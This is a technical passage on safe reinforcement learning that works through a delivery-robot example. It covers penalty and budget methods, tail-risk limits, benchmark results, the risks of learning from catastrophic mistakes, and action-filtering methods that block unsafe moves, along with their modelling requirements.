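The first term is the most reward the robot could collect before it fails. The second is the discounted penalty, which is smallest when failure comes as late as possible. As p grows, this value falls without limit. Once it is low enough, every step out of the kernel is worse than staying inside. Inside the kernel, the best policy never fails and so never incurs the penalty, so a larger p does not lower its value.

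The required penalty can be very large. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the worst safe state has a value of 0, and γ is 0.99. If failure can occur up to 100 steps after it becomes unavoidable, the formula gives a sufficient penalty of about 177. With 1,000 steps, it gives about 2.3 million, because discounting shrinks a penalty that far away to almost nothing.

The proof assumes bounded rewards, a fixed upper limit on the time to failure outside the kernel, and deterministic dynamics. The last condition doesn't hold in the delivery robot's corridors. Even slow driving carries some risk there, so a large enough penalty would keep the robot parked.

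The theorem also applies only when the goal is zero failures. Massiani and colleagues point out that with a positive failure budget, even the right penalty may only make safe and unsafe actions equally attractive, as with the robot's two speeds, so training might produce any mixture of them.

### Why training may miss the safe optimum

The theorem describes optimal policies, which a trained neural network only approximates. With a penalty of 2.3 million, misestimating the chance of failure by one in a million changes a state's estimated value by 2.3, which is more than the reward from two steps. The critic would need to be extremely accurate to distinguish a good safe action from a poor one. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can hamper exploration and cause numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

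HASARD provides a test of this. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO with a fixed penalty and varied its weight. In the task with health items and poison, the results were:

| Penalty weight | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.94 | 50.49 |
| 0.5 | 57.04 | 23.06 |
| 1.0 | 18.30 | 6.03 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The designers ensured that an agent can always avoid costs in these games, so a safe policy that collects some health items should exist. But with a penalty weight of 2, the agent collected nothing. Training apparently stopped at a safe but useless policy, even though that policy was not optimal under the penalty. In the cave, by contrast, doubling the weight from 1 to 2 halved the cost and left the reward about the same.

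### Limiting the worst episodes

A designer who can accept small damage but not disasters can put the limit on the tail of the cost distribution. The usual measure is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst episodes. For the worst share α,

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[ max( C − ν, 0 ) ] / α }

The best ν is a cost that roughly a share α of episodes exceed. The formula then adds the average excess of those episodes to ν. For the two policies that both average 10 euros, it gives:

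| | Skirting-board policy | Glass-wall policy |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 10 |
| Worst 10% | 10 | 100 |
| Worst 1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Worst 0.1% | 10 | 10,000 |

A CVaR limit of 10 for the worst 10 per cent of runs therefore rules out the glass-wall policy. The method still needs no dynamics model, because the policy gradient can use max(C − ν, 0) instead of the ordinary cost.

Focusing on the worst 1 per cent of runs requires more data, because a batch of 1,000 runs provides only ten of them. If a batch contains no glass-wall accident, the policy looks perfectly safe.

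A worst-case critic estimates the spread of future cost as well as its mean, and the algorithm then applies the limit to an estimate of the tail. One simple version assumes that costs follow a normal distribution. For the glass-wall policy, whose standard deviation is about 316 euros, it would estimate an average cost of about 1,074 euros in the worst 0.1 per cent of cases, when the true average is 10,000. For the worst 10 per cent, it would estimate 565 euros, when the true average is 100. A critic that learns the full distribution avoids this error, but it too can predict accidents only if its training data includes some.

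Wang and colleagues limit the probability of entering an unsafe region instead. They train a second function, B, to meet four conditions: it is never negative, it is at least 1 in the unsafe region, it is at most a small number η at every starting state, and on average it never rises from one step to the next. If all four hold, the chance of ever reaching the unsafe region is at most η. For example, if B starts at 0.05, it can reach 1 in at most 5 per cent of runs, because it is never negative and does not rise on average.

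Checking the last condition requires predicting the next state, so the method learns a dynamics model along with the policy, and the bound is only as reliable as that model. The paper reports that, in simulation, its method produces safe runs more often than methods based on expected cost. But it assumes smooth dynamics and excludes contact between objects, such as that in Safety Gym, so it doesn't cover a robot whose main danger is bumping into things.

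### Keeping track of what is left

Sauté RL, which the CRAX benchmark included, applies the budget to each episode. It adds one number to the agent's state, the budget still available, which starts at d and falls by the cost of every step:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ), with z₀ = d

The agent receives its normal reward while z is at least zero, and a large penalty at each step instead once z is negative. A delivery robot that may bump into things twice per run can drive normally at first and slow down after the second bump. A policy without z would have to behave the same way after two bumps as after none. Clean runs also no longer make up for bad ones, because the budget resets with each run.

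With a large enough penalty, the best policy keeps every run within budget if any policy can, but trained policies have done worse. PPO-Sauté usually exceeded its budget in CRAX. On the easiest level of HASARD's cave, its cost was 424, compared with 476 for unconstrained PPO and 44 for the PID version. Its reward of 241 was almost the same as unconstrained PPO's, which suggests that it jumped too.

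A possible reason is that, once the budget is gone, the basic form of Sauté RL gives the same penalty at every step whatever the agent does, so further damage adds no penalty. In the cave, a single jump both earns most of the reward and uses up the budget, and the penalties come afterwards. PPO-Sauté did better in the task of shooting targets near bystanders. On the two harder levels of that task, it had the lowest cost of the four methods that adjust to a budget, but also the lowest reward.

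### States the agent has not met

All these limits apply to the conditions in which the agent trained. If the delivery robot met its budget when crowded corridors were rare, the same policy may exceed it after the company moves more people into the building. A policy trained in simulation on mostly dry floors could likewise exceed its budget on a wet floor.

In that example, the robot had some experience of crowds. It may also meet something that never appeared in training, such as a mirrored wall. The network will still choose an action, but nothing in its training made that action safe, and the cost critic's estimate there is equally unreliable. Even changes that seem minor can matter. In one HASARD task, the agent can pick up night-vision goggles that tint everything green. Tomilin and colleagues note that this would hardly trouble a human player but significantly affects agents that learn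 from images.

As the robot learns to avoid the edge of the ramp during training, it collects fewer examples of how to recover there. If someone then pushes it towards the edge, it has to rely on what the network retained from its early runs. If the push takes the robot outside the viability kernel, the theorem about large penalties does not help, because no policy can prevent failure from there.

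The Lagrange multiplier λ has no further effect once engineers freeze the policy for use, because it influences behaviour only by changing the network's weights during training. If the robot drives into a mirrored wall, the bump sensor will register a cost, but the robot will do the same the next day unless someone retrains it or blocks the route.

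## Why does the possible damage decide whether the method fits?

The delivery robot has 440 collisions in its first 22 batches of training. If each one scuffs a skirting board and costs 50 dollars to repair, the company pays 22,000 dollars by the time the robot has learned to slow down. With the same algorithm and the same number of collisions, the robot would cost the company 440 million dollars in a building where laboratory instruments line the corridors and each collision costs a million dollars.

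A better algorithm would reduce the number of collisions, but not by nearly enough to offset the difference in harm per collision between the two buildings. In the worked example, the number of early collisions ranged from 60 to 860, a factor of about 14, depending on the step size for the penalty weight λ. The harm per collision differs by a factor of 20,000.

*Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) reports simulations in which a ship learned with PPO to follow a path past fixed obstacles. The ship crashed in about 40 per cent of its episodes during the first 200,000 steps. At that rate, a real ship would crash on about four of ten early voyages. The simulated ship never crashed when a predictive filter checked its commands, but such a filter needs a dynamics model.

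### Adding up the cost

Let h be the harm per failure, N the number of failures in training, r the failure rate per run after training, and m the number of runs in service. The expected harm from learning by experience is then

h × ( N + r m )

The alternative is to pay for a dynamics model and a method that uses it to block unsafe actions. Suppose this costs 150,000 dollars and prevents every collision without slowing the robot down. With only the soft constraint, suppose the robot would make 20,000 runs in service at the permitted rate of 0.01 collisions per run.

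| | 50 dollars per collision | 1 million dollars per collision |
|---|---|---|
| 440 collisions in training | 22,000 | 440 million |
| 200 collisions in service | 10,000 | 200 million |
| Model and blocking method instead | 150,000 | 150,000 |

The two approaches cost the same if each collision costs about 234 dollars. If each collision costs a million dollars, the first one costs more than the dynamics model, and a robot that drives fast will have its first collision after about 50 runs.

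Krasowski and colleagues recommend soft constraints where unsafe actions do no major damage. This condition is incomplete, because many small harms can together cost more than a dynamics model. At 300 dollars per collision, no single collision is a disaster, but the company would still save money by paying the engineers to build the model.

The work needed to build a model also varies. Robohub, a robotics website, points out that engineers often know a robot's dynamics already and can write limits such as joint ranges as formulas, which makes a model of the robot itself fairly easy to build. A guarantee that covers its surroundings is harder to get. One popular tool for such guarantees is the control barrier function, which defines a safe region and the actions that keep a system inside it. A survey of these functions, *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement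 Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024), notes that the basic versions require a model of both the robot and its environment, and that building one often takes a lot of specialist knowledge. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, filters with hand-designed barrier functions have worked for systems with up to about 20 or 30 state variables. A guarantee may not be possible for more complicated machines.

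### Using damage to set the budget

A designer who knows the harm per failure can also set the budget in terms of damage. In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) maximised expected return while keeping expected damage below a given limit. They applied this to a robot arm with torque limits, and aimed to keep the damage within the limit at every step of the optimisation.

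We can use the final value of λ to check a budget that somebody set by other means. With d = 0.01, the delivery robot's λ hovered around 21.05 points per collision. If a point is worth 5 dollars to the company, this budget implies that a collision costs about 105 dollars. If a collision really costs 50 dollars, the budget is too strict. A fast run is then worth 4 dollars on average after damage and a slow run 2.95, so the robot should always drive fast. If a collision costs a million dollars, a fast run loses 19,995 dollars on average and a slow run loses 997. Because the robot loses money even at the slower speed, no budget can make it worth running in that building.

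Setting a fixed penalty equal to the true harm does not solve this either, because training may not find the safe policy that a large penalty makes optimal. In simulations in *OptLayer* (2017), a robot arm with a penalty of 20 per collision never learned to avoid an obstacle. A penalty of 1,000 reduced collisions but discouraged exploration. Penalties of 100 and 200 gave similar rewards, but the arm had half as many collisions at 200 as at 100. The penalty that works best for learning may therefore have little to do with how much harm a collision does.

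### Harm that ends the learning

The total of 440 collisions is possible only if somebody repairs the damage each time and the robot carries on. Suppose instead that the company has one robot, and a collision destroys it. At a 2 per cent risk per fast run, the robot will almost certainly be destroyed before it finishes its first batch of 1,000 runs. λ is still zero at that point, so the robot will have learned nothing from the collision.

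The chance of surviving a series of runs is the product of the chances of surviving each one. Even a robot that always drives slowly and averages one collision per thousand runs has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 runs and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000. For this reason, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, judge an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Learning theory usually measures the average shortfall in reward per step, but they point out that this average can approach zero even if the agent makes arbitrarily harmful mistakes.

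A company with a large budget can replace a wrecked robot, so the loss is only an expense. If the robot kills a person, training could resume the next day and the formula would count the death as one more cost, but no number of good runs afterwards would make up for it.

### An agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that in a dangerous world, a very ambitious kind of learner must eventually come to grief. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1. The value V of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, scaled so that a value of 1 means the highest possible reward for ever. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if

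V* − V^π → 0 with probability 1, in every computable environment

where V* is the best value still achievable from the agent's current position. An environment is computable if a computer program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. The theorem also depends on two features of the setting:

- Nothing resets the environment, so mistakes can be permanent.
- In the true environment, no course of action brings the value close to 1. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.

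Under these conditions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed routine of k steps would cause it with probability above some ε > 0. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues describe the second outcome as incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer come to harm.

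The proof first shows that the agent tries everything. Suppose the delivery robot had this kind of guarantee and had driven down a steep ramp at full speed 20 times, with poor results. Some computable environment matches everything the robot has observed but always gives the maximum reward after a twenty-first descent. If the robot never tries again, it will always fall short of the best value in that environment, which contradicts its guarantee. The No Heaven assumption rules out the case where the robot already receives nearly the maximum reward and has little to gain from another attempt. The same argument applies after any number of descents, so the robot must keep trying the ramp as long as it has the opportunity.

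If each descent destroys the robot with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n descents is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that approach the best value only on average over time, where either the event happens or the opportunities for it stop recurring at any steady frequency.

This theorem does not apply to PPO-Lagrangian, which has no such guarantee and may permanently stop trying an action. But it does show that "explore enough to do as well as possible in any world" is a bad specification for an agent that can be destroyed. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent at the bottom of a stairwell satisfies it by doing as well as any agent could from there.

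Cohen and colleagues also give an example of an agent that sensibly stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other action never gives a reward. Otherwise, that action gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent does better to stop trying it. The agent may miss rewards of 1 that begin at step 101, so it is not asymptotically optimal, but its expected result is better.

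### Ways out of the trap

The delivery robot's dilemma over whether to try the goods lift is an example of the Heaven or Hell problem, as it is called in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025). The paper groups the usual solutions by whether they assume that the agent can recover from every error, starts with enough knowledge to avoid catastrophe, or can get outside help. Soft-constraint training assumes the agent can recover, so every bump must leave both the robot and the building in good enough condition for training to continue.

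Their own method lets the agent ask a mentor what to do and apply the answer to similar situations. If a caretaker forbids one dangerous lift, that also warns the robot about similar lifts. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero. Cohen and colleagues propose a related agent, Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more.

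However, Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. So the mentor's rules have to be simple enough for the agent to learn from a limited number of answers.

### Harm too rare to learn from

A cost signal can also fail because the harm is too rare. Suppose fast driving kills someone once in a million runs, and slow driving never does. The chance that a batch of 1,000 fast runs contains no death is

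(1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.999

About 999 batches in 1,000 therefore look perfectly safe, and in those batches the estimated gradient of the cost is zero.

The updates to λ are also too slow. Fast driving still earns 0.4 points more than slow driving, so λ must exceed 400,000 before driving slowly scores higher. If the designer sets a budget of one death in ten million runs and keeps the original step size of 100, a million fast runs with one death among them raise λ by only 0.09. At that rate, λ would reach 400,000 only after more than four million deaths.

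With a step size of a billion, a single death would raise λ to about a million. The robot would then drive slowly while λ fell by 100 per batch, and go back to driving fast after about six million runs. Each change of behaviour would depend on one accident, and the robot would not slow down until the first accident had happened.

A designer can instead penalize something that happens more often than accidents, such as passing within half a metre of a person. Plaut, Zhu and Russell mention that an agent may sometimes detect such close calls, though they consider it unrealistic to observe the exact probability of catastrophe. The penalty works only if fewer close calls mean fewer accidents. A robot could learn to keep its distance from everyone its sensors detect and still kill a child they miss.

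### Harm too rare to rule out

A clean record does not prove much about rare accidents. If a policy fails with probability p per run, and runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that p is below some value with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs this chance to be at most 5 per cent at that value:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / p

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the total rises to about 474,000. At five minutes per run, the delivery robot would need 25,000 hours to complete 300,000 runs, or nearly three years of driving day and night.

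All those runs must use the same policy. Learning algorithms change the policy after every batch, so a robot that keeps learning never builds up a long record with any one version. The building and the people in it must also stay much the same.

Benchmarks use far fewer runs. In the CRAX experiments, Tomilin and colleagues averaged each final policy's cost over 128 episodes. That is reasonable when typical costs are near 25 per episode, but 128 episodes without a failure would only support the claim that the failure rate is below about 2.3 per cent.

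This uncertainty affects the expected damage. At a million dollars per accident, an accident rate of 1 in 100,000 runs costs an average of 10 dollars per run, twice what the delivery robot earns when it drives fast. Even after 300,000 runs without an accident, the company could not be confident that the robot was worth using.

### What makes a setting low-stakes

These failures of the simple sum suggest five tests for whether an agent can reasonably learn from its own mistakes.

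- **Small.** The harm per failure, multiplied by the expected number of failures, should be less than the cost of avoiding them.
- **Bounded.** The worst possible failure should be affordable too, because the average from past runs may not include it.
- **Reversible.** Someone must be able to repair the damage, or the learning stops and the victim goes uncompensated.
- **Detectable.** The cost signal must register the harm, and the harm must occur often enough to influence learning.
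- **Accepted.** The people who may suffer the harm should have agreed to it. The formula adds up losses without regard to who bears them, and the company that earns 5 dollars per run is not the visitor with the broken ankle.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) shows why a limit on the possible loss matters. In its model, an agent can act or abstain. Abstaining gives zero reward, while acting gives at most 1 but can lose any amount. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot safely find out where acting would give a positive reward. Limiting the possible loss changes the problem, because the most the agent can lose from an experiment is then known.

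Physical limits can bound the possible damage. A 20-kilogram robot has 40 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second but only 2.5 joules at half a metre per second. To use this limit, the designer must know the robot's mass and top speed and check for stairs, glass and hot drinks. Deciding that no dynamics model is necessary therefore still requires some knowledge of the dynamics, but that knowledge is much easier to obtain than a model of when people will step through doors.

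The same robot can pass the tests in one place and fail them in another:

| Test | Padded, slow robot in an office | Same robot on a hospital ward |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Scuffs and the odd bruise | A fall could break a patient's hip |
| Bounded | Yes, if stairs are fenced off | No, a bump could disconnect equipment |
| Reversible | Mostly | Often not |
| Detectable | The bump sensor registers contact | An injury may only appear later |
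| Accepted | Staff can agree, but visitors may not know | Some patients cannot give consent |

A designer can reduce the possible damage without changing the algorithm, for example by padding the robot, fencing off the stairs or training at night when visitors have gone. The damage also depends on the type of machine. Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, notes that legged robots are likely to fall as they learn and may damage themselves. Training a software agent is low-stakes only while its actions cannot affect anything outside the training environment.

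### Comparison with the review's criteria

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* gives similar criteria. It recommends soft constraints when violations are recoverable, when the constraints express preferences, and when exploration takes place in simulation. Recoverable violations correspond to the test of reversibility, and preferences correspond to small harm. Exploration in simulation passes most of the tests, provided that the simulator is separate from the world. The review reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as collisions in autonomous driving, attitude limits in aircraft and voltage limits in power grids.

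Judging fit only by the possible damage leaves out whether the agent can detect the harm and whether the people at risk have agreed to the risk, and both matter in practice. For example, the review counts a slight excess of speed as recoverable, but if the speed sensor reads low, the agent will never learn to slow down. People in the corridor may also object to being part of the experiment.

Figures in the review support its advice to train with soft constraints and then add a hard filter in operation. In the studies it covers, violation rates in use were typically zero or nearly zero with hard filters and between 1 and 10 per cent with reward shaping. According to the review, these rates can't be compared directly because the studies used different tasks and measurements. If the rates were shares of runs, 20,000 runs with reward shaping would include between 200 and 2,000 violations. A company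 might accept that if each violation cost 50 dollars, for a total of 10,000 to 100,000 dollars, but it would clearly need the filter if each cost a million.

A better reason to combine soft shaping with a filter is that filters restrict exploration the most, so an agent that trains in simulation without one can discover more. The review's own reason is that soft shaping provides efficient learning while the filter provides safety. This is less convincing because the review also reports that filters cut the number of samples by 30 to 60 per cent on simple tasks, compared with 10 to 25 per cent for reward shaping.

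The combination also requires a model for the filter, so a designer without one cannot follow the advice and has to rely on the five tests. A designer who has a model can use soft constraints to save some trouble in training, but gives up the advantage that Krasowski and colleagues see in them.

### The case for accepting some risk

One objection to strict safety requirements is that no physical system is free of risk. Tomilin and colleagues observe that perfect safety in autonomous driving is sometimes unattainable because pedestrians are unpredictable and sensors are imperfect, so the goal is then to minimise unsafe behaviour. They contrast this with nuclear reactor control, where no error is tolerable. Krasowski and colleagues, however, say that autonomous driving needs hard guarantees, as do power grids and robots that work alongside people.

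The disagreement is partly about what a guarantee covers. Krasowski and colleagues explain that engineers often weaken the requirement to "legal or passive safety", which does not count unavoidable violations that others cause. A delivery robot could still meet that standard when somebody walks into it. Hard methods therefore leave some harm too, and a fair comparison has to count the harm left by both hard and soft methods.

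Caution also has drawbacks. Tomilin and colleagues varied PPO-Lagrangian's budget in CRAX and found that lowering it from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than lowering it from 35 to 25. Refusing to train the agent may even cause more harm than training it. Suppose human couriers with trolleys cause three collisions per thousand runs, and a trained robot that always drives slowly causes one. The robot then prevents two collisions per thousand runs, so it takes 220,000 runs to make up for its 440 training collisions. In one building with 20,000 runs, it prevents only 40 collisions. If a hundred such buildings use the same policy, it prevents about 4,000.

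This argument is strongest when the harms are alike and the people who bear them also benefit. It is weaker when training could kill someone, since a death would be weighed against later savings that might not happen. It also leaves out options other than keeping the couriers or letting the robot learn through real collisions. The company could train the robot in a simulator, or at night in a closed corridor with foam dummies, and get most of the benefit without 440 collisions with people.

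## What do methods that block unsafe actions require?

The alternative to accepting 440 collisions was to pay 150,000 dollars for a dynamics model and a method that uses it to block unsafe actions. Krasowski and colleagues call reinforcement learning with such a method provably safe if it meets the safety requirement at every step, during both training and use. In their survey, they identified 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning.

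### How a safe start stays safe

All these methods rely on a safety function φ(s, a), which returns 1 if it can verify that action a is safe in state s and 0 otherwise. To return 1, it must verify that every possible next state meets the safety requirement and has at least one action for which φ also returns 1.

Suppose the delivery robot is driving at 2 metres per second towards a wall at the end of a corridor. Every half-second it either drives on or brakes. Depending on the floor, braking slows it by between 0.8 and 1.2 metres per second each second, so it may need up to 2² / (2 × 0.8) = 2.5 metres to stop. Another half-second at full speed covers 1 metre. The safety function therefore allows the robot to drive on only if the wall is at least 3.5 metres away.

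A robot that starts far enough from the wall can now never hit it. Each approved half-second of driving leaves it at least 2.5 metres from the wall, which is enough to brake. Once it is braking, it can keep braking until it stops and then stand still. Krasowski and colleagues prove the general result by induction. A system that starts in a state with an approved action can only move to states that also have one, so it always has a safe action.

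The safety function may reject safe actions, but it must never approve an unsafe one. On the best floor, for example, it stops the robot 3.5 metres from the wall, although the robot could safely drive on until it was about 2.7 metres away.

Engineers commonly build the function in one of two ways. They can calculate a control invariant set beforehand, which is a set of states that some controller can keep the robot inside forever. The function then only has to check that the next state will be in the set. Alternatively, the function can predict the range of possible states several steps ahead, assuming the robot takes the proposed action and then a fallback manoeuvre. It approves the action if the whole range stays safe and ends somewhere the robot can remain.

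### What the conformant model has to cover

In the example, the conformant model is little more than the range from 0.8 to 1.2. It can leave out the tyres and motors because it only has to contain the possible outcomes and doesn't need to predict which one will occur.

If the range is too narrow, the guarantee fails without warning. Suppose a cleaner has just mopped the corridor, and the robot can brake at only 0.4 metres per second squared. The function still approves driving on at 3.5 metres from the wall. The robot starts braking at 2.5 metres but needs 5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second, even though the function approved every action it took.

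The designer could extend the range down to 0.4, but the function would then let the robot continue at full speed only if the wall was at least 6 metres away, even on dry days. Engineers can test a model for conformance by checking that it contains all the behaviour they have recorded from the real machine, but this only helps if the recordings include the robot on a wet floor.

### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

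Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods by how they handle actions that fail the safety check. Action replacement substitutes an action that passes, either chosen at random or produced by a fail-safe controller. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. Action masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses.

Suppose the robot can steer up to 30 degrees either way, but the corridor is so narrow that only angles up to 12 degrees are safe:

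| Method | Agent proposes 20° | Agent proposes 10° |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a random safe action | Anything from −12° to 12° | 10° |
| Replacement by a fail-safe action | 0° | 10° |
| Projection | 12° | 10° |
| Masking | 8° | 4° |

The masking row uses a formula that Krasowski and colleagues propose for continuous actions. It scales the full 60-degree range down to the safe 24-degree range, so it also changes proposals that were already safe. The formula works only if both ranges are boxes with the same centre. Masking is simpler with a short list of actions. For example, a policy might give driving fast a probability of 0.7, driving slowly 0.2 and stopping 0.1. If driving fast is unsafe, the mask removes it and rescales the other two probabilities to two-thirds and one-third.

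Projection often relies on a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −α h

so h may shrink quickly while it is large but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. For the delivery robot, h could be its distance to the nearest person minus half a metre. With α = 1 per second and a person standing 1.7 metres away, h is 1.2 and the robot may approach at up to 1.2 metres per second. But if the person might start walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the robot must back away at 0.3. If somebody else is standing close behind it, no speed is safe with respect to both.

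Krasowski and colleagues say that finding an h that always leaves the robot a permitted action is not trivial, especially when obstacles move. Another type of projection plans a few steps ahead and requires the plan to end in a safe set, but they know of no straightforward way to include moving obstacles in it and keep the induction valid. This is a serious limitation for the delivery robot because its main danger is people.

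### Learning from a blocked action

If the agent proposes steering 20 degrees and the filter changes this to 12, the learning algorithm needs a rule for which action to credit with the result. It can record the proposed action, the action taken, or both. It can also record the proposed action and subtract a penalty from the reward for triggering the filter.

The choice between training on the agent's proposed action and training on the filter's correction matters most for algorithms such as PPO, which assume that their data come from the current policy. Training on the corrected action can distort their updates because that action came from the filter. A penalty for each intervention acts as a soft constraint, so the agent learns to avoid actions that trigger the filter.

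### The benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three types of method on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding steady a quadrotor that can move only in a vertical plane. They trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each: TD3, SAC, DQN, continuous PPO, and discrete PPO.

The agents without a filter violated the safety requirement during training and after their learning had converged, while the filtered agents never violated it. Action replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection. Penalising interventions under replacement or projection gave the best results, better than the average unfiltered agent.

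Filtered agents converged about as fast as unfiltered agents or faster, and earned more reward at the start. Krasowski and colleagues attribute this partly to filtered agents having fewer actions to explore. They add that an unfiltered agent can sometimes learn more about its surroundings by trying unsafe actions.

These results are weaker evidence about real machines than they seem. The simulated quadrotor's disturbances came from the same bounded set that the safety function allowed for, so the model was conformant by design. Zero violations therefore confirm that the proof and the software are right, but not that an engineer could write such a model for a corridor full of people. The tasks also suited filters. In both, the agent has to stay near a resting point well inside the safe set, so safe actions mostly earn high reward too. A delivery robot earns more reward by driving fast past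 doors, so a filter would probably reduce its reward more.

The violations after convergence occurred during training, when most of these algorithms still add some randomness to their actions, so the finished policies may have been safer.

### The price of the guarantee

Besides a model, the safety function needs an estimate of the current state with a stated error bound. If the delivery robot's distance sensor can be wrong by 30 centimetres, the robot has to stop driving on at 3.8 metres instead of 3.5. If the sensor sometimes misses a glass wall, no margin is enough. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the perception system needs verification too.

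The filter must also stay in place after training, because an agent trained with a filter may rely on it and the proof covers only the agent and filter together.

These methods can also be too cautious. When the range of possible outcomes is wide, the function can verify few actions as safe. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stands at the side of the road forever. Projection can make this worse because it places the system at the edge of what is safe. Fewer actions are then safe at the next step, and a few bad proposals in a row can leave almost none. Small numerical errors at the edge can also leave the filter with no solution, so it needs a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineer already has a suitable barrier function or planner.

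Methods that block unsafe actions can also require a lot of computation. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the states from which a controller can avoid danger even under worst-case disturbances, and it can handle safe sets of any shape. According to Krasowski and colleagues, it becomes infeasible above about four state dimensions. If the calculation stores a value at 100 points along each dimension, four dimensions need 100 million points and six need a trillion. Even the simplified quadrotor has six dimensions: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, and one for the rate at which the tilt changes.

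Other methods scale better but have limitations. Set-based reachability tracks the range of possible states as a simple geometric shape. The computation it needs grows much more slowly with system size, but it can't represent every safe set. The benchmark used a related method, one step of which would take too much computation for larger systems.

A designer who cannot meet these requirements does not get the guarantee. Several methods still filter actions but replace the conformant model with something easier to obtain.

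### A linear model learned from random actions

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn how each action changes one measured quantity, such as a temperature or a distance. If m is the current measurement, they approximate the next one as

next m ≈ m + g(s) · a

where a small neural network supplies g(s), the sensitivity to the action. Because the formula is linear in a, the filter can calculate the smallest correction directly:

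λ = max( 0, ( m + g · a − m_max ) / ( g · g ) )

corrected action = a − λ g

This λ is also a Lagrange multiplier, but the filter works it out afresh for each action instead of raising it batch by batch.

Suppose the delivery robot has driven 9 metres down a corridor and must not pass 9.5. It chooses a speed every half-second, so g is 0.5. If it proposes 2 metres per second, the model predicts it will reach 10 metres. The formula gives λ = 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 and a corrected speed of 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre per second, which takes the robot exactly to the limit.

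Dalal and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated tasks, in which an agent moved a ball inside a box or steered a spaceship between walls. The filtered agent had no violations in any of ten runs per task. Agents that were instead penalized for coming near the walls had many violations at all six distances tried. On the spaceship tasks, only the filtered agent learned to reach its target, because the others kept crashing and restarting.

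The count of zero violations starts only after the model has been trained. The training data came from an agent that took random actions for 1,000 episodes per task, with each episode ending early if the agent broke the constraint. Dalal and colleagues compare this to an industrial plant, where a cautious backup system takes over when the main one nears its limits. Such a plant may already have the data, but a robot without a backup would have to go through collisions to collect it.

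The formula provably gives the smallest correction if the linear model is right and at most one constraint is active at a time, but nothing guarantees that the model is right. The method also used a safety margin at the walls, and it assumes that one or a few steps are enough to correct a dangerous course. A heavy robot that needs 2.5 metres to stop would need a larger margin.

### Querying a simulator

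In *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and Liu applied the linear filter to the harder Safety Gym tasks, where it failed to reduce violations. They attribute this to the tasks' strongly nonlinear dynamics and the lack of any guarantee that a safe correction exists.

Their own filter does not need equations of motion, but it does need a simulator that it can query. It gives each state a safety index, which in its simplest form is

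index = x_min − x − k ẋ

where x is the distance to an obstacle, x_min is the smallest permitted distance, and ẋ is the rate at which the distance changes. The index rises as the robot gets closer or approaches faster. While it is positive, the filter allows only actions that stop it from rising, and otherwise only actions that keep it at or below zero. To find them, it tries out variations on the agent's proposal in the simulator and picks the closest one that passes.

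The designer has to make k large enough that such an action always exists. In this simplest form, k must be at least the top speed divided by the braking rate. For the delivery robot that is 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 seconds, so at full speed it has to stay 5 metres outside the permitted distance, twice what it needs to stop. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that a larger k made the robot more cautious and lowered its reward.

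The filter comes with a proof that a robot which starts in a certain part of the safe set never leaves it. The proof applies to collision avoidance on a flat surface. It assumes at most one critical obstacle at a time, time steps that approach zero, and a robot that can achieve any combination of acceleration and turning within its limits. In the experiments, the filter had no violations in training and earned about 95 per cent of the reward of other safe methods. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO both had violations, even with a budget of zero.

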